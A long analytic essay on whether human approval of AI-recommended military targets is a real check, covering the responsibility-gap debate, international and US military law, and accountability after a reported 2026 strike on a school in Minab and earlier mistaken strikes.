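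There is a good case that human approval can be a real check. A commander can ask for another image, send a target to the intelligence agencies for vetting or cancel a strike, and keeps these powers when software finds the target. The revised doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever tool they use. People working without AI also approve wrong targets, as they did in Belgrade, so a commander with better information may exercise more control than one working from paper files.

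On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, whose notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, listed accountability and civilian protection among the concerns. If an officer would approve a target whether the building was a barracks or a clinic, her approval puts her name on the decision but does not check it.

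Hehir (2026) warns in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a partly invented intelligence assessment could enter a recommendation and be approved in seconds. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely on what the machine tells them. Neither critic gives a measured rate of careless approvals.

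Hehir's point about evidence is harder to dismiss. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. A military that doesn't know whether software contributed to a strike can hardly show that a person checked what it contributed.

Officials are probably right about who gives the order, but their statements don't address the witnesses' question, which was whether that person could have discovered a mistake. The Pentagon could answer it without naming any target by publishing how long reviews take, how often reviewers refuse approval, and how often they catch planted errors. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence during the approvals before the Minab strike, which is a reason to ask for those figures.

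### US policy and the UN talks in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) discusses this memo alongside a report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

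Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most of the officials said they had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, which are not binding. But the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and GAO thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest. This shortage makes it harder to give approvers the competence they need.

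The revised targeting doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and future systems as ones in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It does not say that every such action would be a strike. If strikes were included, targets that nobody had time to review would be struck instead of held. For example, 20 reviewers who spend 30 minutes on each target can review 320 in an eight-hour shift. If 1,000 targets come in, the other 680 wait when each strike needs approval, but are struck without review when strikes go ahead unless somebody objects. At an error rate of 2%, about 14 of those 680 strikes would be wrong.

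President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to finish the revision and requires a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the new directive should keep, define or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

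Two other parts of the memorandum may matter more for decision support. One orders a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems generally, also within 90 days, and the other orders a training curriculum within 120 days. Unlike a directive on weapons, the governance policy could set a minimum review time or require target files to show dates. The memorandum requires neither, and it heavily emphasizes removing barriers to rapid deployment. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

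The UN talks are held by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works by consensus under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its mandate was to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A draft text from May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Secretary-General António Guterres has gone further and called for a ban on the weapons. The draft's wording on automation bias would suit an officer approving a list of buildings well, but the group's mandate covers autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon says its targeting software is not an autonomous weapon.

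## The argument that no one is responsible

An officer whose approval is nominal signs off on an attack she had no real chance of stopping. If the attack kills patients in a clinic, blaming her seems unfair, but blaming nobody seems wrong too. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that calls for blame when nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. They developed the idea for machines that learn and weapons that choose their own targets, and it is much less persuasive when a person approves each attack.

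### The argument step by step

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that whoever uses a machine accepts responsibility for what it is expected to do, as set out in a written or understood manual. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion. Occasionally neither the user nor the manufacturer is at fault. For example, a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, isn't to blame if it falls into a hole.

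Matthias argues that learning machines make cases where no one is responsible common. Suppose the software that runs the lifts in an office tower keeps adjusting itself to passenger traffic, and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software has changed its own settings since the sale.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Combined, the two papers give roughly this argument:

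1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The operator and the commander lacked control, because the machine made the choice.
3. The developer lacked foresight, because the machine learned from experience after leaving the factory.
4. A machine cannot be to blame.
5. There are no other candidates, so nobody is to blame.

Sparrow's fourth step depends on the claim that blaming something makes sense only if punishing it would, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. An army could destroy the aircraft's computer, but the computer would not suffer. If engineers built a machine that could suffer, destroying it would matter morally as a soldier's death does, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

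He then adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

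### From a weapon that chooses to an officer who approves

Sparrow thought that requiring human approval for every use of lethal force would avoid the dilemma for a while. He did not expect the requirement to last, since combat was becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy could jam the link to the operator. He also saw "a version of the problem" where people make the final decision but rely on AI for their information. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for firing.

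Unlike the robot's commander, the pilot can decide not to fire, just as an officer can refuse a target, so the pilot and the officer both have control over the attack. They may lack knowledge, but Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a study of blame in large organisations, holds that ignorance excuses people only if they neither chose it nor fell into it through negligence. An officer who avoided asking how old the data was therefore has no excuse, but one who asked, received a false answer and had no other source has a good one.

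The second and third steps rely on the machine's independence, which plays no part in the clinic example, where the software only repeated a word that an analyst typed in 2019. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that Sparrow's argument covers only a very narrow range of machines, those able to choose their own ends but unable to feel pain or pleasure, and that it applies to none of the remote or semi-autonomous military robots of their day. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, goes further and calls the idea behind the argument incoherent.

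Sparrow also stipulated that his aircraft made no targeting error, whereas the bombing of the clinic is entirely a targeting error. Almost everyone agrees that deliberately killing surrendering soldiers calls for blame, but it is less obvious that every honest mistake does.

Matthias also considers human approval, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. A pathologist could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he rejects this as a general solution because people want the program for places that have no pathologist. He argues that supervision also fails when a machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. An officer approving targets can face both problems, but the army decides how many officers to assign and how long they have for each target. If it gives them 20 seconds, it has created the conditions Matthias describes,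 and its commanders have to justify that choice.

The argument therefore applies only in a limited way to decision support. An approver who had no means of finding an error, and was not at fault for lacking them, is not to blame for it, but someone else may be.

### Five excusable mistakes

The argument looks most plausible when a harm comes from many small mistakes. Suppose five people handle the 2019 barracks record after the building becomes a clinic in 2023.

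1. In 2023 a second analyst notices a queue of civilians outside. She isn't allowed to edit the record, so she sends a change request. A week later she moves to another post and forgets to ask what happened to it.
2. A database manager has 600 requests waiting and orders to start with air defences. He mistakes hers for a duplicate and closes it.
3. A software engineer moves the observation date off the main screen because test users found the screen crowded. She announces the change but doesn't think of asking people who work with old records.
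4. A targeting officer checks 30 of the 300 records on a list and finds nothing wrong. The clinic is not among the 30.
5. A colonel asks him whether he has checked the records. He says yes, meaning the sample, and she approves the list.

The strike kills 30 patients. They might well have lived if any one of the five had done slightly more, but few people would call any of these mistakes a serious wrong. By the argument's own standards, nobody on the list is to blame. The software did not have to learn or choose anything for this to happen, which supports the claim in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) that gaps can also arise in bureaucracies and other systems without learning machines.

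The strike looks less like bad luck to someone who can see the whole process. Suppose each of the five mistakes happens one time in three, independently of the others. All five would then happen to about one out-of-date record in 243. At the illustrative rate of 1% a year, about 950 of 10,000 ten-year-old records would be wrong, and about four of those would lead to a strike. None of the five people could have known this from their own part of the process, but the general in charge could have estimated it by measuring how often each mistake happened.

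The fifth step of the argument is therefore too quick, because it leaves out whoever designed or ran the process. If the general never measured anything, he is a sixth candidate, and his failure is a serious one. If he did measure, fixed the worst faults and still lost a clinic, the deaths may be an accident for which nobody is to blame, but an investigator would have to examine his conduct before concluding that.

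### Objections and replies

Critics have challenged several of the argument's other steps.

**The commander chose to use the system.** Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but aren't fully responsible for them. He thinks this makes it hard to hold their commanders responsible either. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that adults who arm children and lead them into battle are plainly responsible for the killings, just as someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and doesn't go along is negligent. By the same reasoning, a commander who uses software without finding out its limits can be to blame for the resulting mistakes.

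The military usually compares weapons that choose their own targets to artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that blaming the commander for such a weapon's choices would mean blaming him for decisions he did not control. This argument doesn't apply to a commander who approved an attack on a particular building, because he made that choice himself.

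A defender of the responsibility gap could say that the commander is to blame only for taking a risk, and would be equally to blame if the building had been empty. But a drunk driver who gets home safely is as much to blame for taking a risk as one who kills a child, and nobody concludes from this that no one is to blame for the child's death.

According to Thompson, an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she did not foresee exactly what the subordinate would do. She should have known this if, for example, staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. A commander who demands a thousand targets by morning from ten-year-old records is in a similar position.

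Matthias argues that this sort of foresight doesn't settle the question of responsibility. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he writes, does not guarantee that a particular lift will. He is right that a commander can't work out from an error rate which building is the clinic, but blame seldom requires such detail. A man who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is to blame when he hits someone, even though he couldn't say beforehand whom he would hit.

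Foresight isn't enough to make a commander blameworthy, though. Every commander knows that some strikes will go wrong, and it would be unfair to blame careful commanders for all of them. Simpson and Müller therefore add a "tolerance level", the reliability that a system ought to have given its costs, its benefits and who bears the risk. Nobody is to blame if a well-built bridge collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, but the engineer is to blame if it collapses because she put too much sand in the concrete.

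Sometimes a single failure can't show whether a system met its standard. If a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug exceeds that rate. Similarly, suppose an army accepts one wrong record per 1,000 approved targets. If an audit of 10,000 targets finds about ten wrong records, the process has met its standard, but if it finds 40, someone has let the process fall below it.

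Simpson and Müller accept that some harms will remain for which nobody is to blame, and think this tolerable if the risks are fairly distributed and as low as engineers can make them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. The objection is a good one for software that behaves unpredictably, but weaker for an old target record, where the main precaution is simply to look at the building again. Fairness is a harder problem, since the patients in the clinic bear the risk and get nothing in return.

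**Someone can accept responsibility in advance.** Champagne and Tonkens propose that a senior officer or politician could sign a "blank check", agreeing to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do. Blaming a person who had no part in a decision is normally scapegoating, but they argue that free and informed consent makes it fair. The person gives up some freedom in exchange for the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens claim only that Sparrow overlooked this possibility, and they don't endorse the use of such weapons.

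Someone who thinks no one is responsible can answer that a promise to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. If a general agrees to answer for a strike he knew nothing about, the bereaved have someone to accuse, but they still don't know who did wrong. The promise could still do some good, because a general who will lose his job over a bad strike has a reason to test the software first. That depends on the general actually losing his job, and Thompson warns that officials often "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences.

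**Organisations can be responsible.** An army or a company could answer for a harm that no single member could have prevented. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson thinks the dispute matters little, because a government can fine or condemn an organisation either way. An organisation also has more money than any officer to compensate victims, and more power to change its procedures.

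Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation, because this treats its careless and careful members alike. Champagne and Tonkens add that fining a company works only because it hurts people who have a stake in the company. An army has no shareholders, so taxpayers would pay the fine and the officers responsible might hardly notice it.

### Many hands and crumple zones

Two other ideas describe what goes wrong in such cases without claiming that nobody is to blame.

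Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He rejects the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together, and argues for examining each person's part and excuse.

One common excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. The colonel in the example might say her deputy would have approved the list if she had refused. Thompson points out that the deputy could say the same about the next officer, so accepting the excuse from one person would eventually clear everyone. He also recommends describing the harm precisely. Investigators may be unable to say who is responsible for "the bombing of the clinic", but they can easily find out who closed the change request without reading it.

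Even after such an inquiry, the individual faults may look small compared with the harm. Thirty deaths can't be divided so that each of the five people is to blame for six. Thompson accepts that something is left over after individual blame is assigned, which may explain why a responsibility gap seems so plausible after a disaster. But people can still be to blame for their faults even when that blame seems too small for the harm.

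The reported facts about Minab fit shared responsibility better than they fit no one being responsible. If the press accounts are right, several people had information or a warning that they could have acted on, from the analyst who noted the change in 2019 to the commanders who bypassed the alerts. The public can't yet judge how much blame each of them deserves.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure, in which blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

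Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on "human error".

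Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen it. Operators are more likely to be blamed unfairly when an accident makes the news immediately and they seem to have been able to prevent it.

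An officer who approves targets fits that description. Her name is on the order, she has the formal power to refuse, and the public seldom learns what was on her screen. The Pentagon official who told CNN where responsibility lies named the operator first, then the chain of command. So far, however, the press coverage of Minab shows no sign that a junior officer has become the crumple zone.

The three diagnoses can apply to the same strike. Investigators may fail to work out what each of the many people involved did, conclude that nobody is clearly at fault, and leave the colonel with the blame because hers is the only signature. They can guard against this by asking what each person knew and could have changed, including those who designed the software and those who set the pace of work.

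### What a signature leaves open and what it hides

"Responsibility" covers several things, and a nominal approval affects each differently. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds. Applied to the colonel who approved the strike on the clinic, they look like this:

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | What her signature does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Hides the gap, because it supplies a name |
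| Moral accountability | Being able to explain one's reasons to others | Leaves the gap open, because she can say only that the file called the building a barracks |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining themselves to a body that can question and judge them | Partly hides the gap, because "an officer approved it" sounds like an explanation |
| Active responsibility | Recognising a duty to prevent harm, and being able and willing to fulfil it | Hides the gap until the strike, because the others think she will catch any mistake |

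Because the colonel signed, only people who know how little she could see will notice the culpability gap. Her lack of reasons is much easier to discover, since a relative of one of the patients would only have to ask her why she thought soldiers were in the building.

Public accountability requires an explanation of the error as well as the name of someone responsible. The clinic's patients and their relatives would need to know how the word "barracks" went uncorrected for seven years. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that when data passes through many organisations, people harmed by an error may not know whom to ask about it. According to Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*, AI could make investigations harder if nobody can reconstruct how a program reached its recommendation, though good digital logs could make them easier. The UN expert group on autonomous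 weapons has adopted the non-binding principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A government can follow that principle by naming an officer without explaining how the error happened.

The gap in active responsibility matters most for preventing the next strike. Some people may not realise that they have a duty, like a database manager who sees his job as clearing a queue. Others may know their duty but lack the training or the nerve to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully but give in to pressure from their superiors. Punishing the colonel afterwards would not correct either problem, and might persuade the others that checking was her job rather than theirs.

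Thompson suggests that organisations appoint people, before anything goes wrong, to look for faults in their procedures and to fix them or recommend changes. The organisation would hold these people to account if they didn't. They need to be independent of the managers whose work they examine, and to know that work in detail. These requirements conflict because the best-informed people tend to be insiders with friends in the organisation.

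He admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more of them, but the new people would have a precisely defined job. If a named officer had been required to report every month on change requests that staff had closed without looking at the site, the analyst's note about the queue outside the clinic would have appeared in a report in 2023, three years before the strike. If the officer had left it out, investigators would have known whom to question.

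## Who answers in law and in practice

A state can break the law with a mistaken strike even if none of its officers has committed a crime. The legal duty to check a target is broad, but the rules for punishing someone who fails to check are much narrower, and victims seldom have a court that will hear their claims.

### The duty to verify a target

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike treats these duties as customary law, which also binds states outside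 the treaty.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Planners who choose a building as a target weeks ahead, for example, can order a new photograph or search for the address online. The article covers planners as well as the officer who approves the attack, so her approval doesn't excuse the people who prepared the target file.

A deadline can make checking harder, as the order for an overwhelming first assault on Iran did. But whether a check was feasible should depend partly on whether the hurry was justified for each target. Otherwise, an attacker could escape the duty to check by hurrying. Surprise is a good reason to hit missile launchers in the first hour, but a weaker one for hitting an unverified building that planners could have left for the third day.

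Article 52(3) of the same treaty requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school or a house, is not serving a military purpose. The Pentagon rejected this presumption in its law of war manual until 2023, when it revised the manual to tell commanders to treat people and objects as protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

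The presumption gives limited protection against stale data because it depends on somebody having a doubt. A colonel whose file lists a site as "barracks", with no date, has no doubt, but she might if the file also included "last observed 2016". At the illustrative rate of change of 1% a year, about 10% of ten-year-old records are wrong, but the treaty doesn't specify whether a 10% chance of error counts as doubt.

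The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, laid waste to northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him over the destruction because the danger had looked real to him, but convicted him on other charges.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on a civilian building breaks the law when the attacker makes an honest mistake. On one view, it does whatever the attacker believed. The United States holds that it does not if the attacker believed, reasonably and in good faith, that the building was a military target. The disagreement matters less for Minab than it might seem, because failing to verify the target is a separate violation, and a belief based on a careless check is hard to call reasonable.

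Three legal analyses from the weeks after the strike agree that the United States probably failed in this duty. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data on a fixed, visibly converted building with a duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake". Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), points to outdated intelligence and an apparent failure to check it against other sources.

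All three relied on press reports of a preliminary inquiry, so they couldn't rule out that staff had made a reasonable check that failed. But it is hard to think of a reasonable check that would have missed both the painted playground and the school's website.

Bo also argues that the duty covers how an army sets up its software. She says such platforms let planners choose the datasets and can flag old data, so a headquarters that leaves those settings wrong has already failed to take a feasible precaution. Her argument is sound if Maven had such a setting for this kind of record. If it didn't, the fault lies in the staff's belief that it did, and an investigator would need to find out where that belief came from.

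### The state

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which the United States has joined, makes a warring state responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. A claimant doesn't have to find a guilty individual, which matters when the people who know and the people who act work in different offices. At Minab, one analyst reportedly noticed the change of use and other staff selected the target. A claimant can use both facts against the state, but a criminal court can't combine them to convict one person.

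A 2004 ruling on Eritrea's bombing of the Ethiopian town of Mekele is a close precedent. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school there and killed dozens of civilians. An arbitration commission that the two countries had set up held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions, without finding that it had aimed at the school.

If the United States broke the law at Minab, it owes the victims full reparation, which according to Human Rights Watch includes compensation and rehabilitation. It must also investigate, because a credible allegation is enough to trigger that duty under both the Pentagon's own rules and customary law, according to Just Security.

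Enforcing these duties is much harder. Eritrea and Ethiopia had agreed to arbitrate, but the United States and Iran have no such agreement over Minab. After the Vincennes disaster, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, partly under a 1955 friendship treaty, but the United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2018.

American courts are largely closed to such claims too. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims arising from combat activities in time of war. A federal appeals court held that the exclusion applied even though Congress had not declared war, and said the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

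### Individuals and the dispute over recklessness

A criminal case against an individual depends on that person's state of mind. Consider three colonels who each approve an attack on the barracks that has become a clinic:

| What the colonel knows | Her state of mind |
| --- | --- |
| She doesn't look at the date and doesn't think about whether the record is old | Negligence |
| She sees the date, realises that civilians may well be there now, and approves anyway to meet a deadline | Recklessness |
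| She knows that the building is a clinic | Intent |

The first colonel has probably not committed a war crime, and the third has. Lawyers disagree about the second.

Just Security argues that recklessness isn't enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Article 8 makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", and Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. On this reading, a prosecution is unlikely to succeed if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

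Human Rights Watch uses a broader definition, in which a serious violation is a war crime if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly. This definition has legal support outside the Rome Statute, since the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. In late March Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that the United States should investigate Minab as a war crime.

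In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further and found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes its finding that American conduct "went beyond mere negligence" because forces struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk" that it was civilian. The mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, which the Rome Statute does not list separately. The mission and Just Security are therefore applying partly different rules, so both could be right.

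In law, "indiscriminate" attacks include those that aren't directed at a specific military objective, so the term can cover a precision missile that hit the building it was aimed at. The mission applied it here because nobody had confirmed that there was such an objective. A defence lawyer would reply that the planners did direct the attack at a specific objective, a naval facility, and were wrong about where it was. The mission also condemned a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, in that case because it judged the weapon too imprecise for a populated area. Central Command denies having made that strike.

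The evidence for recklessness at Minab is mixed. According to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*, the mission cited statements in which President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed practices that protect civilians. Those statements may have encouraged carelessness, but they are weak evidence of what a targeting officer knew about one building. The mission also reasoned that repeated hits showed the school was the intended point of impact. The repeated hits rule out a stray missile, but they are as consistent with a mistaken target record as with a reckless decision.

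The mission worked without American cooperation. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it relied on 73 interviews, images and expert advice, and applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would. It can't bring charges, although prosecutors may use its findings. The White House dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The two press accounts of what happened inside Central Command point to different states of mind. If commanders saw alerts about old data and bypassed them, as CNN's sources say, they knew of a risk and went ahead, which would help a prosecutor. If staff believed that Maven would flag old intelligence, as officials told Bloomberg, they thought somebody or something had dealt with the risk. That looks more like negligence and would help the defence.

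Even the first account leaves a problem of scale. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets, and each has a 0.5% chance of being in civilian use without anyone having noticed. The risk for any one building is small, but the chance that at least one is civilian is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The commander can be almost certain that the list contains a terrible mistake without having a particular reason to suspect the school. If that near-certainty were a crime, even careful commanders would be guilty. A prosecutor would have a stronger case by showing that the commander refused an easy check that could have found the mistake, because even a small risk is hard to justify when removing it takes so little effort.

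Bo accepts that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. This is a familiar way to prove what someone was thinking, and it would work well against an officer who refused to open a photograph. But she goes too far in saying it would be difficult to argue that the staff neither intended the attack nor consciously accepted the risk. Staff in a hurry who trusted an old label might have done neither, and the Belgrade bombing shows that many reviewers can sincerely believe the same wrong address.

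The International Criminal Court probably can't try anyone for Minab, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian soil, but that could also let prosecutors examine the prewar killing of protesters, which the UN mission called a crime against humanity.

### Commanders who should have known

The Rome Statute also makes superiors liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28(a), military commanders are liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Article 28(b) sets a less strict test for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated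 them. Just Security gives this civilian test when it describes the liability of commanders.

A general can't escape liability by deliberately staying uninformed. If his headquarters received repeated warnings about deliberate attacks on clinics and he never read them, a court could find that he should have known.

But Article 28 helps little with an honest targeting error, because it requires a crime by the subordinates. If the officer who selected the former barracks didn't know it was a clinic and committed no crime, the general isn't liable under Article 28, however careless his supervision. If the officer knew about the patients and sent the file forward anyway, the general could be liable for failing to find out. The lower standard applies only to what the commander knew about his subordinates' crimes, not to the crimes themselves. A commander who personally approves an attack on a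 place he knows to be a clinic is guilty even without Article 28.

In 1945 an American military commission applied command responsibility to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. It sentenced him to death for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines, although prosecutors had not shown that he ordered the massacres. The killings were deliberate, so the commission didn't have to decide how far a commander is liable for a staff's mistakes.

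### Soldiers charged with dereliction of duty

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for members of the US armed forces, punishes dereliction of duty. Prosecutors must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect. They don't need to prove intent to harm civilians, so Just Security considers Article 92 the more realistic basis for a prosecution over Minab.

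The penalties are modest for a strike that killed more than 150 people. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, dereliction of duty that causes a death can bring up to 18 months in prison if it was negligent and up to two years if it was wilful.

Tying a duty to a particular person is the difficult part. An officer who dismissed an alert telling staff to re-verify old information would be the easiest to charge, because the alert is evidence of both the duty and her knowledge of it. She might answer that her commander had ordered the staff to skip the checks, which would turn the inquiry to the commander. A staff member who believed that Maven checked the dates would have a better defence, particularly if nobody had trained her on it. Under the manual, a person who tries earnestly but lacks the ability is not derelict.

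The charge also does not cover many of the people involved, because Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, according to Just Security. Many employees of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintained the record, are civilians, as are the officials who ordered the pace of the first assault and the engineers who designed the software. Courts-martial could therefore punish the officers closest to the strike but leave out civilians who shaped the conditions they worked in.

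### The software supplier

*Koohi* also protects suppliers. The relatives argued that defects in Aegis had contributed to the disaster, but the court dismissed their claims against the companies because allowing them would have created a duty of care towards people American forces fired on, which Congress had meant to exclude. If the same reasoning applies to targeting software, families from Minab would probably lose a suit against Palantir before a court examined how Maven worked. Since *Koohi*, judges have disagreed about how far the protection extends when a contractor departs from its instructions.

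Suppliers have another defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a military helicopter whose escape hatch had trapped a pilot under water. A supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

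The last condition is the most relevant to Maven. Palantir denies responsibility for the data. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir employees, some of them former senior officers, also work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If these employees had heard staff say that Maven would catch old records, and knew that it wouldn't, they would have known of a danger worth reporting. There is no public evidence that this happened.

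Criminal liability is less likely. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and someone who supplies the means for a crime is generally liable only if their purpose was to help it happen. Selling software for use against lawful targets doesn't meet that test.

The Pentagon therefore has more power over its suppliers than any victim does. It can require by contract that the software show on screen which checks it has not performed, and withhold payment until it does. Such a clause would have helped Central Command's staff more than a lawsuit years later.

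### What followed four earlier mistakes

Of the best-known earlier cases, the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, led to the widest disciplinary action. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and had given the US military its coordinates, which were on the no-strike list.

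According to the military's own account, the crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing, and didn't have the no-strike list on board. Ground forces asked them to attack a government compound that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had moved away from its normal position to avoid a suspected missile, and the compound's coordinates led the crew's sensors to an open field. The crew then picked a nearby building that seemed to fit the description, but it was the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match. After the charity telephoned to say that its hospital was under attack, the staff took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening.

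The protected-site data was correct this time, unlike the data in the Belgrade and Minab cases. A program that compared the crew's coordinates with the list could have raised an alarm in less than a second.

Central Command investigated and found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Its commander said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. His position on recklessness was therefore much the same as Just Security's.

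| Case | Discipline | Prosecution | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes, 1988 | None. The defense secretary turned down a letter of censure for one officer | None | $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, in a 1996 settlement |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers | None | $4.5 million to the bereaved and injured, and $28 million for the building |
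| Hospital, Kunduz, 2015 | Action against 16 people, including a general, from counselling to removal from command | None | $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, plus $5.7 million towards a new hospital |
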